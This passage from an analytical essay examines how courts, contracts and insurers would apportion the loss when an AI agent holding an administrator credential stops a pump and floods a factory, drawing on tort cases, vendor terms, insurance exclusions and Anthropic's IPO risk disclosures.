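Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage. The water company pays $7 million: $6 million for its own fault and $1 million for the supervisor's, because it is liable for its employee. The vendor owes $3 million. If the vendor has gone out of business, the factory, which did nothing wrong, bears that $3 million.

Under joint and several liability, the factory can collect the whole $10 million from any one defendant. It will usually pick whichever has the most money or insurance, and that defendant must then recover the others' shares from them. If the vendor is insolvent, the water company has to cover the vendor's $3 million share.

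The argument for joint liability is that each defendant's carelessness caused all of the damage. Either the company, by restricting the credential, or the vendor, by making its agent ask before stopping a pump, could have prevented the flood. The objection is that someone barely at fault can end up paying for nearly everything. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman was hurt on a Florida racing ride when her fiancé's car hit hers. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, but Disney had to pay 86% of her damages.

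Florida has since abolished joint liability for most negligence claims. In 1986, California voters kept it for economic losses, such as repairs and lost business, but abolished it for pain and suffering. The factory's loss is entirely economic, so in California it could collect everything from either company. In Texas, a defendant is normally liable for the whole loss only if its share exceeds 50%, so the factory could collect $10 million from the water company but no more than $3 million from the vendor. England and Singapore keep joint liability.

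Several liability also gives defendants a reason to blame companies that aren't in court. If the water company persuades the jury that the model developer was 10% at fault, and the factory never sued the developer, the factory may have to start a second case to recover that $1 million. A careful claimant therefore sues everyone who might be at fault, which makes the first case slower and more expensive.

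### Contribution between defendants

A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution. California courts mostly call this equitable indemnity. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), a teenager injured in a motorcycle race sued the organisers, who blamed his parents for supervising him badly. The California Supreme Court kept joint liability but let the organisers seek a share from the parents in proportion to their fault. By the same rule, a water company that paid the factory $10 million could claim $3 million from the vendor.

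In theory, an employer can also recover from a careless employee. The House of Lords allowed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a claim against a lorry driver who had backed into his own father. British insurers soon agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. In California, section 2802 of the Labor Code would usually stop the company from charging the supervisor $1 million.

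An early settlement can change how much each party pays. If the vendor settles with the factory for $1 million and a California judge finds that it did so in good faith, the factory's remaining claim falls to $9 million and the water company loses its right to contribution from the vendor. The company then bears $2 million of the vendor's share. The judge should reject a settlement that is far out of proportion to the vendor's likely share, but nobody knows at that point what share a jury would assign.

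The company may also have given up most of its claim against the vendor by contract. If the contract validly caps recovery at $250,000, and the cap covers contribution claims, the company bears $9.75 million of the loss even though it was only 70% responsible for the flood.

| Rule and circumstances | Water company bears | Vendor bears | Factory bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, everyone can pay | $7 million | $3 million | $0 |
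| Several liability, vendor insolvent | $7 million | $0 | $3 million |
| Joint liability, company pays first and recovers in full | $7 million | $3 million | $0 |
| Joint liability, vendor insolvent | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| Joint liability, company pays first, claim capped at $250,000 | $9.75 million | $250,000 | $0 |

The cap limits only what the water company can recover from the vendor. If the factory collected the $10 million from the vendor instead, the vendor could recover $7 million from the company and would still bear its own $3 million share. The vendor's bill could be twelve times larger, under the same percentages and contract, because the factory chose to pursue the vendor rather than the company.

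The victim doesn't have to wait for these disputes, since they take place after it has been paid. In IMDA's paper, the Singapore working group considered building on this with a strict liability scheme that would name one party, chosen for its financial capacity or its closeness to the harm, to compensate the victim first and then seek contributions along the supply chain. The group thought choosing this party would be complex. For physical damage, the connecting firm seems the natural candidate, because a victim can usually find out whose pump it was. But that firm would need a real right to recover from the others, which a $250,000 cap would defeat.

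### When the injured party was careless too

Suppose the factory had ignored two flood warnings and left its most expensive machines on the lowest floor, and the jury found it 20% at fault. A California court would reduce the award by 20%, to $8 million. English and Singapore courts also reduce damages by the claimant's share of responsibility.

Texas and Florida would reduce the award too, but a claimant who was more than 50% at fault recovers nothing there. A few states, including Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, still follow the rule that any carelessness by the claimant generally defeats a negligence claim. Even a 1% share of the fault could cost the factory $10 million in those states.

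These rules will matter more to customers than to neighbours, because a neighbour such as a factory downhill from a pumping station can rarely do much about the station's software. A customer like PocketOS, which left a powerful token where its agent could find it, first has to explain its own choices.

### What should move the percentages

Jurors get little guidance on how to convert carelessness into percentages. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lists factors for them to consider: the nature of each party's conduct, including how aware it was of the risk, and how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm. English courts award whatever contribution is "just and equitable" in view of each party's responsibility. Neither test provides a reason to assign the vendor 30% of the loss rather than 20% or 50%, and two reasonable juries could easily disagree.

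IMDA's group thought that control could guide how the loss is shared, which makes sense if control means what a party could have changed. The water company chose the credential, so it starts with a large share. The vendor's share should rise if its software offered only all-or-nothing access, because the company then had no way to grant partial access. It should fall if the vendor supplied a read-only mode and the company switched it off.

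What each party knew should also count heavily. The vendor's 30% share would be too low if the agent had stopped a pump at another utility in March and the vendor kept quiet. It would be too high if the vendor had warned every customer and the water company's engineers filed the warning without reading it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who compared agents to hammers, has conceded that a tool that behaves unexpectedly raises new questions. He asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for an unforeseen result, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

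A firm further from the accident can sometimes prevent it more cheaply than the firm closest to it. The restricted credential would have cost the water company $40,000 a year. Suppose 500 utilities use the vendor's agent, and the vendor could have added a confirmation step before every pump command for $100,000 a year, or $200 per customer. If that step worked as well as the credential, the vendor could have prevented the flood more cheaply, and a jury could reasonably assign it more than half of the fault. But a confirmation step may be much less effective than a restricted credential, because people approve dangerous requests so readily.

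Each party's share of the benefits is the weakest guide to dividing a loss. IMDA's group suggested asking whether each party's risk reflects that share, but it had in mind harm that nobody could have foreseen. If someone was careless, dividing the loss by profit would have the odd result that a vendor that sold a defective agent below cost would owe less than one that sold the same agent at a profit. The argument is better suited to a legislature deciding who should pay when everyone took care.

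### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to divide fault between an inattentive user and the maker of an automated system. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

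The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the two victims' losses at about $129 million, and because Florida applies several liability, Tesla owed only a third of that. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla alone has to pay. McGee had settled before the trial, so the jury assigned most of the fault to someone who wasn't a defendant.

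The verdict is not final. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The states must be counting only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would bring the punitive damages down to about $128 million, because three times the full $129 million is more than the $200 million the jury awarded.

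The plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, did too little to keep them attentive, and advertised it in ways that encouraged them to trust it too much. An AI agent vendor might do much the same by letting customers connect an IT-ticket agent to pump controls, providing approval requests that nobody can read, and promising that the agent runs by itself. After the Tempe crash, the Uber operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges and Uber did not, but *Benavides* suggests that a civil jury can blame the user for not watching and still hold the maker liable for making that inattention likely.

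The case is weaker authority on the percentages. One jury's percentages don't bind another, and this jury was comparing a driver's carelessness with defects in a car's design and warnings. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, so a supervisor who only failed to watch might get a smaller share.

The appeal could matter to agent vendors even though the Eleventh Circuit would apply Florida law. The Chamber wants the court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", an argument close to the common-practice defence that failed in *The T.J. Hooper*. If the court agrees, vendors will quote the ruling when a claimant says their agent should have had a safeguard that competitors also left out.

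### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

Companies in the supply chain often decide in advance who will bear a loss. In a disclaimer, a company denies responsibility for some kinds of harm. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, often including claims that outsiders bring against them.

None of these binds the factory, which signed nothing. It can sue the vendor for the full amount regardless of the vendor's terms, and the contract then determines which company ultimately pays.

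An indemnity would protect the vendor if the factory chose to pursue it. If the water company had promised to cover all third-party claims arising from its use of the agent, a vendor that paid the factory $10 million might recover all of it, including the $3 million for its own fault. California courts usually want clear wording before they will make one company pay for another's active negligence. The vendor can also collect only what the company that made the promise is able to pay, so it gains little from a start-up's indemnity.

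Caps give vendors less reason to spend on safety. Suppose a better design would cut the yearly chance of the flood by one percentage point. A vendor that expects to bear $3 million of the loss would save an average of $30,000 a year by adopting it. If the vendor's liability is capped at $250,000 and the factory collects from the water company, the vendor would save only $2,500 a year. A design change costing $10,000 per customer would be worthwhile for the vendor only in the first case.

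A large utility may manage to negotiate a higher liability cap or a lower price, but a consumer clicking "I agree" won't. IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain passes its risk down, users will bear most of it, though they are often the least able to understand or prevent it. The group asked whether there should be a point beyond which disclaimers have no effect, and left that for further study. In the meantime, it thought developers shouldn't overstate an agent's reliability and then rely on a sweeping disclaimer.

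### What the large vendors' terms provide

In 2025, the standard business terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud generally limited the vendor's liability to the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, and they excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. Under such a limit, a water company paying $20,000 a year would have recovered at most $20,000, so the $250,000 cap in the example is generous by comparison.

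The three vendors also promised to defend business customers against claims that their services infringed someone's intellectual property, and the liability cap mostly did not apply to that promise. They made no similar general promise about accidents. A customer whose agent copied a photograph might therefore have had far better protection than one whose agent flooded a factory. Customers promised to defend the vendor against certain claims arising from the customers' own data or misuse.

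Liability caps were lower for consumers. OpenAI's cap was the greater of $100 or twelve months' fees, and Anthropic's was the greater of $100 or six months' fees. Someone paying $20 a month could recover up to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, which would probably cover little of the loss if an agent emptied their bank account.

Vendors revise these terms often and vary them by customer. Anthropic, for example, has separate *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* for American schools. Large customers negotiate their own terms. The liability cap deserves at least as much attention as the price when a firm is about to connect an agent to its pumps.

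### When a court will not enforce the cap

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents a party from using a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), a barbecue sauce seller accused its manufacturer of trying to take over its business with a supermarket chain. Their contract excluded damages for lost profits. The California Supreme Court held that section 1668 applies to limits on damages for wilful injury as well as to complete exclusions. California courts also generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for future gross negligence.

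These exceptions won't often help the water company. A vendor that carelessly left out a confirmation step hasn't injured anyone wilfully, and a court would probably enforce a liability cap between two businesses. The result could be different if the vendor hid its knowledge that the agent stopped pumps so that it could win the contract.

In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and allows it to limit other negligence liability only if the term is reasonable. IMDA points to a similar Singapore statute. In the EU, a company that is liable under the new Product Liability Directive can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. The night worker hurt in the flood could therefore claim in full from the agent's manufacturer, even if the worker had accepted the manufacturer's terms.

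Anthropic warns in its stock market prospectus that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal, which cites Reuters.

### The economic loss rule

A customer facing a low liability cap might sue in negligence instead. The economic loss rule, which defeated the claim over the turbines in *East River*, often bars such claims by leaving purely financial losses to the parties' contract.

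In the English case of *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the cable that supplied a factory with electricity. The factory had to remove the metal from its furnace, which reduced the metal's value, and it could not process four more batches before the power returned. The Court of Appeal awarded compensation for the damage to the metal and the profit lost on that batch, but nothing for the other four, because that loss did not follow from any damage to property.

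The flooded factory's machines are ruined, so it can claim for them and normally for the business it loses while replacing them. But if a factory across town merely lost its water supply when the pump stopped, its loss would be treated like that of the four missing batches.

Customers face a stricter version of the rule limiting negligence claims for purely financial losses. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a homeowner accused his bank of carelessly handling his requests to change the terms of his loans. The California Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim because his losses were purely financial and arose from his contract with the bank. A business that lost a week's profits because its AI agent mispriced its goods would have the same trouble suing the vendor for negligence. It would have to rely on its contract, which may cap the vendor's liability at a few thousand dollars.

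Fraud is one exception to the rule. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier had falsely certified that its helicopter parts met the agreed specification, and the California Supreme Court let the buyer sue for fraud although its losses were financial. A vendor that sold an agent with invented test results might face a similar claim. Another exception is a special relationship between the parties. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the same court let a restaurant sue a builder whose delays had cost it business, though the two had no contract. The builder was working on the restaurant's premises, so it knew who would suffer from a delay. PocketOS's rental customers could try the same argument against Railway, but a cloud provider with many thousands of customers knows much less about the businesses that depend on each one.

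The rule is fair to two companies that negotiated a price for the risk, but it is harder to defend when a small firm accepted standard terms because every vendor offered much the same ones.

### Whether ordinary insurance covers an agent

In practice, many victims' compensation depends on whether the defendant is insured. The factory's own property insurer may pay first, if its policy covers this kind of flood. That insurer can then take over the factory's claim and sue the water company and the vendor, so insurers may be on both sides of the case.

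The water company would claim on its general liability policy, which ordinarily covers damage to other people's property. Until recently such policies had no terms about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions for them. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. Insurers can choose whether to add either.

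Verisk defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent's command to a pump probably counts as such content, since the model generated it. The company could argue that the flood arose from a badly chosen credential, but the credential had no effect until the model used it.

A California case gives the company a better argument. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down his pistol's trigger mechanism. While he was driving off-road, a bump set the gun off and the shot injured a passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded injuries arising from the use of a vehicle, but the insurer still had to pay because his careless work on the gun was a separate cause that the policy covered. If the water company had also let a flood barrier rust open, it could argue that the barrier was a separate cause. The credential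 wouldn't count as one, because it was dangerous only with the agent attached.

Other policies may not cover what a general liability policy excludes. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* sorts incidents by the policy they might fall under. In one of its examples, two agents are coordinating a task when one tells the other about its owner's working patterns and clients. That could fall under professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's services, or under cyber insurance. But cyber policies commonly exclude damage to physical property, so if a company has a cyber policy and a general liability policy with Verisk's broad exclusion, neither may pay for the flood damage to the factory.

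### Policies written for agents

Specialist insurance for AI risk is starting to appear. A post from LawAI, a legal research institute, names AIUC, Armilla, Testudo and Vouch among the start-ups that offer dedicated policies or help insurers price that risk. Its author, who works for AIUC, leaves open whether this market will spread good practice or merely help policyholders avoid liability.

A policy's terms matter more than its label. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy, developed by Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla's example was a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. Such cover suits gradual deterioration. An agent that handles 499 alarms correctly but floods a factory on the 500th is still 99.8% accurate, so its owner would want a policy that pays for a single disastrous action.

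Insurers have good reason to ask about access and monitoring before they sell such a policy. They could require separate credentials for each agent, approval for irreversible actions, working logs and a tested way to stop the agent. If a firm answers wrongly, the insurer may seek to cancel its policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer hit by ransomware, alleging that it had falsely stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication to protect administrator access. The company agreed to treat its policy as void from the start. A firm that declares that all its agents follow least privilege, while one of them holds the administrator credential, could likewise discover after a loss that it has no cover.

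Insurers still learn less from a questionnaire than from an inspection. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature without developing the means to verify customers' security. Insurers could charge for the risk but did little to reduce it. CSIS fears that AI is moving too fast for insurers to take that long again. It proposes, among other measures, a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems. The database would also give juries better figures for the Hand formula.

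*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) makes a more hopeful case that insurance can help reduce AI-related harm. Insurance could do so here if the premium depended on how much access the agent had. An insurer that charged the water company $150,000 a year more for an agent with the administrator credential would give it an immediate reason to buy the $40,000 restriction, whereas charging every agent owner the same premium would not.

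### What Anthropic told investors

Developers have the same problem on a larger scale. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported that the company could face claims from customers and users over rogue agents under an uncertain legal framework. The report drew on Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters had seen a month before the company filed it publicly on 26 October 2026, ahead of a planned Nasdaq listing.

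The prospectus leaves open whether the law will treat what an agent does as a product, a service or something else, which could decide whether strict product liability applies. It also leaves open when an agent's act binds the person or company that deployed the agent. It gives deleted data and financial transactions as examples of agents' actions that may be hard to reverse.

Companies write these warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't told about a risk. The warnings make it harder for Anthropic to argue in a future case that it could not have foreseen an agent deleting a customer's data, although they are not predictions or admissions of fault.

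In its IPO filing, Anthropic says that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. A $10 million flood is far smaller than that, but a flaw in one model could cause thousands of such floods at once. Losses like these are hard to insure because insurers depend on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time.

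Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Anthropic could pay the rest itself, but a small vendor might not be able to pay even its $3 million share of the loss from one flood. Under several liability, the factory would bear whatever the vendor could not pay.
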